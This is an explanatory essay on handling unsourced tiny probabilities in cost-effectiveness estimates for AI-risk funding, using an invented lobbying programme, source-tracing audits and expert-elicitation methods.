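# Handling Unsourced Tiny Probabilities in Expected-Value Estimates for AI Risk

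## The calculation and where the tiny probability enters it

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. Charitable funders use the same arithmetic to compare projects whose results are uncertain, counting lives saved instead of dollars. They then divide each project's cost by its expected value to get its cost-effectiveness, usually in dollars per life saved.

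Funders of work on AI risk make these estimates too. The catastrophe they hope to prevent could kill everyone, so the stakes are enormous, but the chance that any one project prevents it is tiny, and usually nobody has measured it. If the figure used for that chance is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the estimate is wrong by the same factor.

Estimates for health programmes have firmer inputs. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for its top charities, which provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination. These figures start from programmes that researchers have studied, but GiveWell still calls them "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally.

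GiveWell also counts only what the extra money causes. In its illustration, a charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and another $2 million where malaria is rarer, at $8,000 per life saved. A donor who gives after the charity has raised the first million pays $8,000 per life saved, regardless of the average. Similarly, a political campaign gets no credit for a law that would have passed anyway.

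### An invented programme

The programme and numbers below are fictitious. A group asks for $2 million to seek a law requiring AI companies to report incidents.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $2 million |
| Probability that it causes a law that would not otherwise exist | 1% |
| Share of the risk of AI catastrophe that the law would remove | 0.1% |
| Baseline risk: the probability of the catastrophe without the programme | 5% |
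| People who would die in the catastrophe | 8 billion |

If the law came into being, the risk would fall by a thousandth of its value, from 5% to 4.995%. The programme has only a 1% chance of bringing that about, so the reduction to credit to it is

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million. This product is the programme's probability of making a difference, meaning the change in the probability of catastrophe that the programme causes. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it comes to 4,000 expected lives, at $500 each. The word "expected" matters here. In nearly every way the future could go, the programme saves nobody from the catastrophe, and in about one in two million it saves everybody.

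The funder could instead give the $2 million to a charity that saves a life for $5,000, a price within GiveWell's range, and save 400 people. The programme would match that in expectation if its product were 400 divided by 8 billion, or 5 in 100 million. The estimate is ten times this break-even product.

The estimate is a product of three probabilities, so if each is too high by a factor of 2.2, the tenfold advantage disappears.

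### Basis points per billion dollars

People who compare such projects often measure how much risk a given sum removes, without counting lives. Their unit is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. The invented programme removes 0.005 basis points for $2 million, which is 2.5 basis points per billion dollars, or $400 million per basis point. The billion is only a unit, since nobody could usefully spend that much on 500 campaigns for the same law.

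Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used this unit in 2023 to compare twelve hypothetical projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. A project that removed about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars was roughly ten times as cost-effective as the nets. The invented programme needs to remove 2.5 basis points per billion dollars for the same tenfold advantage over its own alternative. The two figures need not match, because Rethink Priorities counted people over the next 120 to 180 years and the example counts only those alive now. Rethink Priorities also declined to distinguish between projects within a factor of ten of each other, because the estimates were too imprecise. By that standard, the invented programme only just counts as better than its alternative.

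Two of the twelve scenarios show where such a margin can come from. Both assume that a successful project removes between 1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars. In one, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that any effect is good, and the expected reduction is 0.3 basis points. In the other, both chances are 90% and the expected reduction is 3.2 basis points. The tenfold difference comes almost entirely from two probabilities that the modeller chose.

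Estimates of how much to pay for a basis point of existential risk reduction vary widely, which makes it hard to judge whether $400 million is a good price. Nuño Sempere collected several earlier estimates in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review for the charity analysts SoGive. One person's gut feeling was $100 million to $1 billion. Another worked from the cost of saving people now alive and got $3.5 billion. A figure from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, implied $20 billion.

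Sempere argues that part of the spread comes from confusion about which question is being asked. A donor choosing between AI risk and global health should ask at what price the AI project saves lives more cheaply. With 8 billion lives at $5,000 each, the answer is anything under $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction, which is the invented programme's break-even point expressed in different units. A donor who has already decided to reduce existential risk should ask how cheaply other projects can achieve the same reduction, and Sempere's estimate for technical AI safety research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The invented programme could therefore be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets and still be a poor purchase for the second donor.

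Published arguments use the same kind of product. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, per billion dollars, which is 25 times less than the figure for the invented programme. They intend these as cautious lower bounds and say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates.

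If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's figures yield 80,000 expected lives saved at $12,500 each, which is less cost-effective than malaria nets. They reach the opposite conclusion because they also count future people. Even on their most restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. Critics are suspicious of this reasoning because a large enough stake can make up for almost any probability, however small.

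### Baseline risk and the probability of making a difference

Of the three probabilities in the product, the baseline risk is the one that people have studied most, though they have not come close to agreeing. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, restates the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. (Disempowerment need not kill anybody, so the example is already being generous when it pairs 5% with 8 billion deaths.)

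In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe there means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Replacing the 5% in the invented programme's calculation with 2% or 10% makes the cost per life $1,250 or $250, both below $5,000.

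A high baseline risk is not enough to show that a particular proposal is worth funding. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. On that basis, the economist Charles Jones finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. For a funder considering a single proposal, the difficulty is estimating how effective that proposal would be.

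The suspicion about huge stakes is called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue with finite numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, sensibly pointing out that the larger the promised sum, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man both has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he maximises expected value, and the offer is worth 100 expected happy days, compared with one for the wallet.

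Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, doubted that Pascal could always protect himself by growing more sceptical as the offers grew. A few symbols can express an unimaginably large number, so if someone judges a claim's probability by how complicated it is to state, the promised reward can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, disagrees both with people who dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging and with the common reply that it cannot be one because the probability of doom is high. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth,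 but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, since the probability of hell is 50%.

That answer is unpersuasive because the 50% is the baseline risk, which would be just as high if the stranger had never appeared. The decision depends on the probability that handing over the wallet makes a difference. In the invented programme, the baseline risk is 5% and the probability that the programme makes a difference is 5 in 10 million. The 5% enters the calculation only as one factor of that smaller number.

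One commenter on Thornley's post thought he had misread the retort. The commenter argued that people who cite a high probability of doom are often discussing what a government or society should do, where it is reasonable to assume that a large risk can be reduced. Thornley accepted this for the world or the US government, but he thought the assumption was far too doubtful to leave unstated for an individual. A $2 million programme is much closer to an individual's position than to a government's.

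Thornley answers those who do call the work a mugging by saying that the chance of making a difference isn't that small. He says the outcome is still open, and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these people indirectly. This is a fair reply to someone who puts the chance at one in a bajillion, but it gives little support for 5 in 10 million, because a chain of four links is compatible with very different probabilities. If each link has a one-in-ten chance of passing the influence on, the chain works one time in 10,000. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, it works one time in 100 million. In either case, the person at the far end must still do something that averts the catastrophe.

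A further comment on the example was that tiny chances stop looking like a mugging when many people can take them and the effects add up. At 2.5 basis points per billion dollars, spending $40 billion on equally good projects with additive effects would reduce the risk by one percentage point, an option that a mugger's victim doesn't have. Another comment was that small chances of averting disaster come with small chances of causing it, and that people in the field disagree about which respected projects are harmful. Thornley accepted that the estimate should include both chances. The product for the invented programme should therefore be a net figure. If the programme also had a 4.5 in 10 million chance of causing the catastrophe, it would only break even.

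Smallness alone is a weak reason to distrust a probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that airlines train pilots for engine failures that happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that astronomers look for asteroids whose chance of a devastating impact is around one in a million per century or less. Few people think either group is falling for a Pascal's mugging. A commenter there suggested that the problem is probabilities that people have more or less made up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. That seems right for the invented programme. Its product is half of one in a million, not far from numbers that engineers handle routinely, but engineers have failure records, and nobody has a record of how often $2 million produces an AI reporting law or how much catastrophe such a law prevents. An unsourced probability is one that nobody can trace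 to data, a stated model or a documented judgement, and the 1% and the 0.1% are the most likely examples here.

Better values for those two inputs would reduce parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which factors belong in the model and how they are connected. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (2009) links it to the simplifications and scientific judgements made in building any model. For instance, the invented programme's model leaves out the possibility that a weak reporting law takes the place of a stronger one, and trying other values for the 1% would not reveal that omission.

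## Tracing each number to its source

You can find out whether a probability is unsourced by tracing it back to whoever first wrote it down. This audit has four steps, none of which requires an opinion about AI.

1. List every input to the model, including any that sit inside spreadsheet formulas. A missing factor counts as an input too, because leaving it out of a product has the same effect as setting it to 100%.
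2. Open the source that the estimate cites for each number. If that source cites another, open the other one, and go on until you reach a dataset, a calculation or a person. Redo any change of units on the way.
3. Write down what the original number refers to: which event, by what date, and on what condition. Compare this with what the model needs.
4. Give the number a grade.

| Grade | What lies at the end of the trail |
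|---|---|
| Measured frequency | A count of how often the event happened in comparable cases |
| Model output | A calculation, whose own inputs need grades |
| Documented elicitation | People's answers to a recorded question on a recorded date |
| One person's guess | A figure that somebody put forward |
| Placeholder | A number that somebody entered so that the model would run |
| Untraceable | Nothing, or a source that does not contain the number |

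The grades describe how well a number is sourced, so a number with a poor grade can still be right. Placeholders and untraceable numbers always count as unsourced, and so does one person's guess, unless that person wrote down the reasoning. Model outputs need particular care, because a calculation can look like evidence even when its inputs are guesses.

*Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) sets out NUSAP, an established system for grading the numbers that scientists give to governments. It is named after the five things it records. The numeral is the figure itself, and the unit is what it counts. The spread is the ordinary margin of error, and the assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the figure and its margin. The pedigree describes how people produced the number.

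An assessor scores the pedigree from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria: the theory behind the number, the data behind it, how well reviewers accept it, and how far specialists agree. For data, experiments score 4, historical or field data 3, calculated data 2, educated guesses 1 and uneducated guesses 0. For agreement, 4 means everyone but cranks accepts the result, 2 means rival schools dispute it, and 0 means nobody has an opinion.

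Pedigree is separate from spread because a larger sample can reduce the spread without improving the pedigree. The 5% median for AI catastrophe comes from 1,321 researchers, but their answers are educated guesses, so it scores 1 for data. Another thousand answers would make the median more precise but leave the score at 1. *Science for the Post Normal Age*, a later essay by the inventors of NUSAP, explains that they wanted people outside the specialist community to be able to see such differences too.

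### The misattributed 0.75%

In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year university student, estimated in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* that one additional AI safety researcher does as much good as donating an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Hazem deliberately chose sceptical inputs, hoping to establish a lower bound that doubters would accept.

One of those inputs was a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to a forecasting group with a strong record. A member of the group replied in May that Samotsvety (2022) had published a figure of 25%, and that even the group's lowest individual forecast was higher than 0.75%. Hazem could not say where 0.75% had come from, but thought the most likely explanation was a failure to double-check the number while using the AI model Claude to find sources.

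The member found a second error. Hazem had cited a forecast the group supposedly published in January 2026 of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, would arrive. The group published no such forecast then, and its real one was from January 2023. Several online articles gave the 2026 date while linking to the 2023 forecast, so Hazem may have copied somebody else's mistake.

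The post contained clues that something was wrong. Hazem first described 0.75% as roughly where the group "would land based on their AGI timelines", which is an inference about the forecasters, but the results section presented it as their own figure. Hazem also wondered whether the whole field cuts the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, but a risk of 0.75% can't fall by 3 percentage points.

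The error matters a great deal because the result is proportional to this input. Hazem reports that a risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure in a 2022 forecasting tournament, would roughly halve the result to $2.5 million a year. A risk of 25%, which is 33 times as high as 0.75%, gives about $170 million a year.

Since the mistake had made the estimate too low, the member concluded that the argument basically held up. Hazem was lucky that the error went in that direction. If the 0.75% had been 33 times too high, the corrected answer would have been about $150,000 a year. Some people can afford to give that much, and for them the model's conclusion that they should do research instead would have been wrong.

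The 25% needs checking as well. It comes from eleven members of Samotsvety, who gave their probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The figure for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining was 14%. The same forecasters put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. None of these figures is the probability that AI kills everyone, since people might survive a takeover, but a careless reader could take any of them as the group's probability of doom. The group published no reasoning with the forecasts. The 25% does come from a documented elicitation, but anyone who uses it in a model should state the event and the condition beside it.

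Hazem's other inputs get a mixture of grades.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk each time total research effort doubles | 5% | The low end of a forum commenter's 5–10% | One person's guess |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hazem's judgement | One person's guess |
| Output of a new researcher, relative to the average | 0.3 | Publication records at Norwegian universities | Measured frequency, but for other researchers |
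| Share of a GiveWell donation's value that survives if AGI goes well | 10% | Hazem's invention | Placeholder |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births, a risk of extinction and a chance of recovery | Model output |

Hazem names two inputs that strongly affect the estimate and have no empirical basis. One is the 5% cut in risk per doubling. The other is a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI wipes out humanity, which Hazem uses to calculate the 90 billion. With 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% risk gives 165 billion expected future people. Hazem halves that number to account for a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, then adds the 8 billion people alive now to get about 90 billion. At 0.2% per generation, the same calculation would give over 800 billion.

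Hazem also found no measurements behind the 30% and doubted that anyone could ever make them. These admissions are to the author's credit, but they also show where the estimate is weakest. The 0.75% was easy to correct because it was attributed to a named group that had the actual number. Nobody has the correct figure for the effect of doubling AI safety research, so that estimate can't be corrected in the same way.

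### Illustrations and funding bars

Some numbers with a clear source still mislead readers because they were never meant as estimates. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom considers a future that might hold 10^52 human lives and gives that figure a 1% chance of being right. He then calculates the value of reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He doesn't name a project that would achieve this reduction or say what it would cost. He uses this tiny reduction to show that, with so much at stake, almost any reduction would be worth having.

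Bostrom concludes that the cut in risk would be worth a hundred billion (10^11) times as much as a billion lives. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, redid the multiplication. One per cent of 10^52 is 10^50, and multiplying that by the 10^-20 cut in risk gives 10^30 lives, or 10^21 times a billion lives. Bostrom's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would invalidate an estimate for a real project, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, because either number is large enough for his purpose.

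In his series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad aims to show how people have inflated estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. The series opens with a milder passage from the same Bostrom paper, in which Bostrom values a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. Critics can reasonably challenge the number of future lives in that calculation, because Bostrom presents it as conservative. The same criticism doesn't apply to the millionth of a percentage point, since he could have chosen any small number. The invented programme's product of 5 in 10 million is 50 times as large as Bostrom's figure, but this isn't evidence for or against the programme.

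Authors can also turn their own illustration into an estimate. In an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill asked readers to suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.001%. In the 2021 version, they reach the same 0.001% by multiplying a 0.1% risk by a 1% reduction in that risk, and they call the 1% an estimate. They may have had good reasons for both factors, but splitting a supposed number into two factors adds no evidence unless at least one of them has a source.

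The 0.1% figure has an indirect source. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, both with a median estimate of 5%. They accept that people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, but think this applies much less to the AI researchers. To be cautious, they then lower the figure to 0.1%, a fiftieth of the median. The reduction is their own judgement, but readers can check the surveys it starts from.

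By the grades above, the 1% is a guess by two people, because the two authors cite no source for their claim that $1 billion would cut AI risk by that much. They also use a 1% cut for pandemics, but they take it from a published paper, which drew on World Bank figures and put the cost at $250 billion. They call that cost very conservative.

Readers can also mistake a funding bar for an estimate. A funding bar is the least that a project must achieve per dollar before someone would fund it. Grilo uses a bar of 2.17 in 10 trillion, measured as the reduction in extinction risk per dollar, when he sets out the reasoning he later attacks. He multiplies it by 1.4 × 10^52 expected future lives and gets about 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar.

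Grilo says the 2.17 is the median of six funding bars he had collected. In basis points per billion dollars, they were 0.05, 1, 1, 3.33, 6 and 10. The median of six numbers is the average of the middle two, so the decimal places come from averaging 1 and 3.33, not from a measurement. The 3.33 came from Linchuan Zhang, who had called the thinking behind it very fragile. The six people were talking about existential risk, so Grilo had to assume that they would have given similar answers for extinction.

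A funding bar is not evidence of what a dollar achieves, just as a pass mark of 60 is not evidence that any student scored 60. Using the bar as evidence can even be circular. One person who answered the same forum question as Zhang assumed that long-term grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, then worked out what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true. Anyone who used this bar to compare AI projects with global health would get the same assumption back as a result. Grilo adds that, as far as he knows, people always guess these reductions in risk directly.

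The bars also mix the two questions that Sempere separates in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point, the 0.05 in Grilo's list, is only a threshold for beating global health work. Sempere illustrates the confusion with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

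Sempere offers three thresholds of his own. The most demanding starts from the $3 billion to $15 billion that he thinks is available for reducing existential risk. If spending all of it removed the whole risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%, each basis point of reduction would cost about $5.4 million. He would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For the least demanding threshold, he imagines 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. The middle threshold is the cost of technical AI safety research, with a median of about $27 million per basis point. The invented programme costs $400 million per basis point, which is below the upper limit but about 15 times the median for safety research.

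That comparison is only as reliable as the $27 million figure, which depends on how much existential risk the AI safety community has removed so far. Sempere's guess is 0.01% to 2%. He explains in a footnote that he set the lower end above zero because the reduction can't be completely insignificant, and settled on 2% for the upper end because it is definitely below 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%. SoGive, which commissioned the review, suspected that the true figure could be higher.

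The date needs checking too. Sempere posted the review in July 2026 but wrote it some years earlier, and his range for the number of people in AI safety starts from a 2022 count. The review also contains a unit conversion error. He describes the illustrative default settings in a Rethink Priorities model as a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. At least one of the figures is wrong, and the gap of about 80-fold is larger than the one in Hazem's post.

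### Grading the invented programme

Suppose that the funder now asks the group behind the invented programme where its three probabilities come from.

| Input | What the funder finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, 5% | The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers | Documented elicitation |
| Probability of causing the law, 1% | The director chose it and kept no notes | One person's guess |
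| Share of the risk that the law removes, 0.1% | The group cites another organisation's proposal, which does not contain the number | Untraceable |

The 5% has the best grade, but it fails part of the third step because the survey also counted disempowerment. It also differs slightly from the risk the model needs, which is the risk without the programme, because the researchers were not told to ignore such laws. This second mismatch is harmless because the programme changes the risk so little.

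The 1% and the 0.1% are both unsourced. The funder has three options for handling an unsourced number, and the best is to replace it. For the 1%, somebody could count how often comparable campaigns have produced laws that would not otherwise have passed. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists whether laws pass among the few outcomes in this field that researchers can compare across times and places, though the samples are usually small. Nobody can count averted catastrophes, so a better estimate than the 0.1% would have to come from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people.

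If no replacement is available, the funder can solve for the break-even value. With the other inputs unchanged, the programme matches the $5,000 charity if the law removes 0.01% of the risk. The funder can then ask whether there is good reason to think the law would remove at least that much, without needing to know where 0.1% came from.

If nobody can answer that either, the group should withdraw the estimate. Hazem put a clear correction at the top of the post but left the rest unchanged, so people can still quote the $5 million without the correction. The invented group would do better to delete the $500-per-life figure from its proposal. It can still explain what the law would require of AI companies and why it expects that to help.

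## Getting and combining expert judgements about governance projects

The estimate for the hypothetical programme still has two unsourced figures: the 1% chance that the programme gets the law passed, and the 0.1% of the risk that the law would remove. The funder can look up some of the information it needs to replace the 1%, but it has to ask experts for the rest. Their answers will depend on which experts it asks and how it words the questions, and two reasonable ways of averaging the same answers can give results that differ by a factor of 50.

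### Splitting the project into questions

Nobody has relevant experience to draw on when answering "How likely is this programme to prevent a catastrophe?", and nobody will ever learn the answer. Smaller questions are easier to think about, and for some of them anyone can check what happened by a known date.

| Question | Invented answer | Will it resolve? | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the law pass by the end of 2029 if the programme gets its $2 million? | 6% | Only if the funder pays | Legislative staff, lobbyists, political scientists |
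| Will it pass by then if the programme gets nothing? | 5% | Only if the funder refuses | The same people |
| If it passes, will the agency enforce it within two years? | 50% | Yes | Former regulators, compliance lawyers |
| If the agency enforces it, will the reports reveal a dangerous fault in time? | 20% | In part, from smaller incidents | Accident investigators, AI safety researchers |
| If they do, will the response prevent the catastrophe? | 1% | No | AI safety researchers, security officials, forecasters |

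These answers are made up and reproduce the programme's original numbers. The 1% is the difference between 6% and 5%, and 50% × 20% × 1% gives the 0.1%. People answering about enforcement, faults and prevention should imagine a world in which the catastrophe would happen without the law, because the law can avert it only in that world.

The funder can never fully check the estimate that the programme raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, from 5% to 6%, because it will see what happens either with the programme or without it, but not both. Small errors in the estimate also matter a great deal. If the true chance with the programme is 5%, the programme achieves nothing, and if it is 7%, the programme achieves twice as much as estimated. The funder should therefore ask the same person for both figures and have them explain the difference, for instance by naming the legislators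 who might change their votes.

A question put to experts has to define in advance what counts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. If the question had been looser, the panellists could have disagreed about whether it had resolved. The invented funder has to decide whether a state law counts, or an agency rule, or a law that covers only the largest companies. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said that it had spent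 about six months on definitions for an earlier project, and that defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe took three pages.

The question must also ask for the quantity used in the model. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best described AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert would answer 23% whether they were certain of that share or thought it barely more likely than not. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

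Splitting a question into steps can itself lower the answer. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate path to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A panel of eight could easily include one such person. As a check, the funder can ask half the panel for the overall figure before showing them the steps.

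Experts estimating the chance that the law passes should start from a base rate, the share of comparable attempts that succeeded. Only a few per cent of bills introduced in the US Congress become law, but *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), which followed 98 issues, found that about 40% of lobbying campaigns in Washington succeeded. The rates differ so much because members of Congress introduce many bills that nobody expects to pass, while lobbyists concentrate on issues where change is possible. Neither rate measures the effect of lobbying, since some successful campaigns asked for changes that would have happened anyway. Experts should write down which base rate they chose and why their estimate differs from it. To get a base rate for enforcement, an assistant could count how many earlier reporting laws led to a penalty within two years.

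### Choosing the experts

AI researchers know how companies train models and how models fail, but this gives them no special insight into what a committee chair will do with a bill, or whether companies will respond to a reporting law by looking less hard for incidents. Former regulators have watched companies respond to such laws, but few of them could say which AI faults might lead to a catastrophe. Each group should answer the questions it knows about. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it studied AI's economic effects, surveying 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

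People who agree to answer questions about AI risk may also be unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, which explains some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also not a random sample. A funder that recruits its panel at AI governance conferences will have a milder version of the same problem.

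The programme's own staff know things that no outsider does, such as which legislators return their calls. But they also want the grant, and they probably wouldn't be working on the campaign if they thought it was hopeless. The funder should use their facts but keep their probabilities separate. It can ask the staff first, then give outside experts the facts without the staff's estimates, so that the outsiders don't anchor on them.

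Suppose the staff say 1% and the outsiders say 0.1%, and the programme would only break even at 0.1%. The funder should record both figures and ask the staff what the outsiders have missed. If the staff can name something, such as a sponsor who has privately agreed to introduce the bill, the outsiders can revise their answers. Otherwise the funder should use the outsiders' figure in the model. Staff can also earn more trust over time by forecasting their own milestones, such as a committee hearing by June, which the funder can check against what happens.

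### Reasons before and after discussion

The Delphi method is a common way to run a panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as a structured way to reach consensus through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. A small version for the invented programme could go like this.

1. Each expert privately writes down an answer to each question, with the base rate and the main reasons.
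2. The organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts discuss the largest disagreements on a call, in groups of three to five.
4. Each expert privately answers again and writes down what changed their mind, if anything did.
5. The organiser keeps both sets of answers and does not press anyone to agree.

The first round is private because once a senior person has said 1%, the others' answers are no longer independent. The second set of reasons lets the funder see whether people changed their estimates because of an argument or because they were tired of arguing.

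The best-known attempt to do this for AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the tournament brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made forecasts privately, then exchanged arguments online, and could earn money by persuading others.

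At first, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, these medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts might have lowered their estimates because of the arguments or because of the news that summer. In the published version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

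The participants' accounts suggest some reasons. One spent 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls. Karger recalled that somebody cited a philosopher's estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was only an opinion, and the two made no further progress. A funder with five experts can avoid most of these problems by getting them on the phone.

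The composition of the groups also makes the gap hard to interpret. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' 3% estimate partly reflects which of them were willing to stay through months of debate.

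The institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 any time soon. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the less worried participants may understand their opponents better. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, and somebody with a typical view who assumes this will predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments.

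### The expert panel and conditional forecasts

The tournament's main successor is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. According to an institute summary, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and when. In 2026 it repeated a question from the first survey about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

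Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely on smaller disasters. In the mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Everybody can draw on records of industrial accidents and cyberattacks to answer this question.

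The panel also answers conditional questions, which ask how probable an outcome is if something else happens. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that also used a conditional question. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two, and an 18% chance if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Conditional forecasts are useful because readers may learn whether the condition was met long before the outcome is known, and can then ignore the forecasts that no longer apply.

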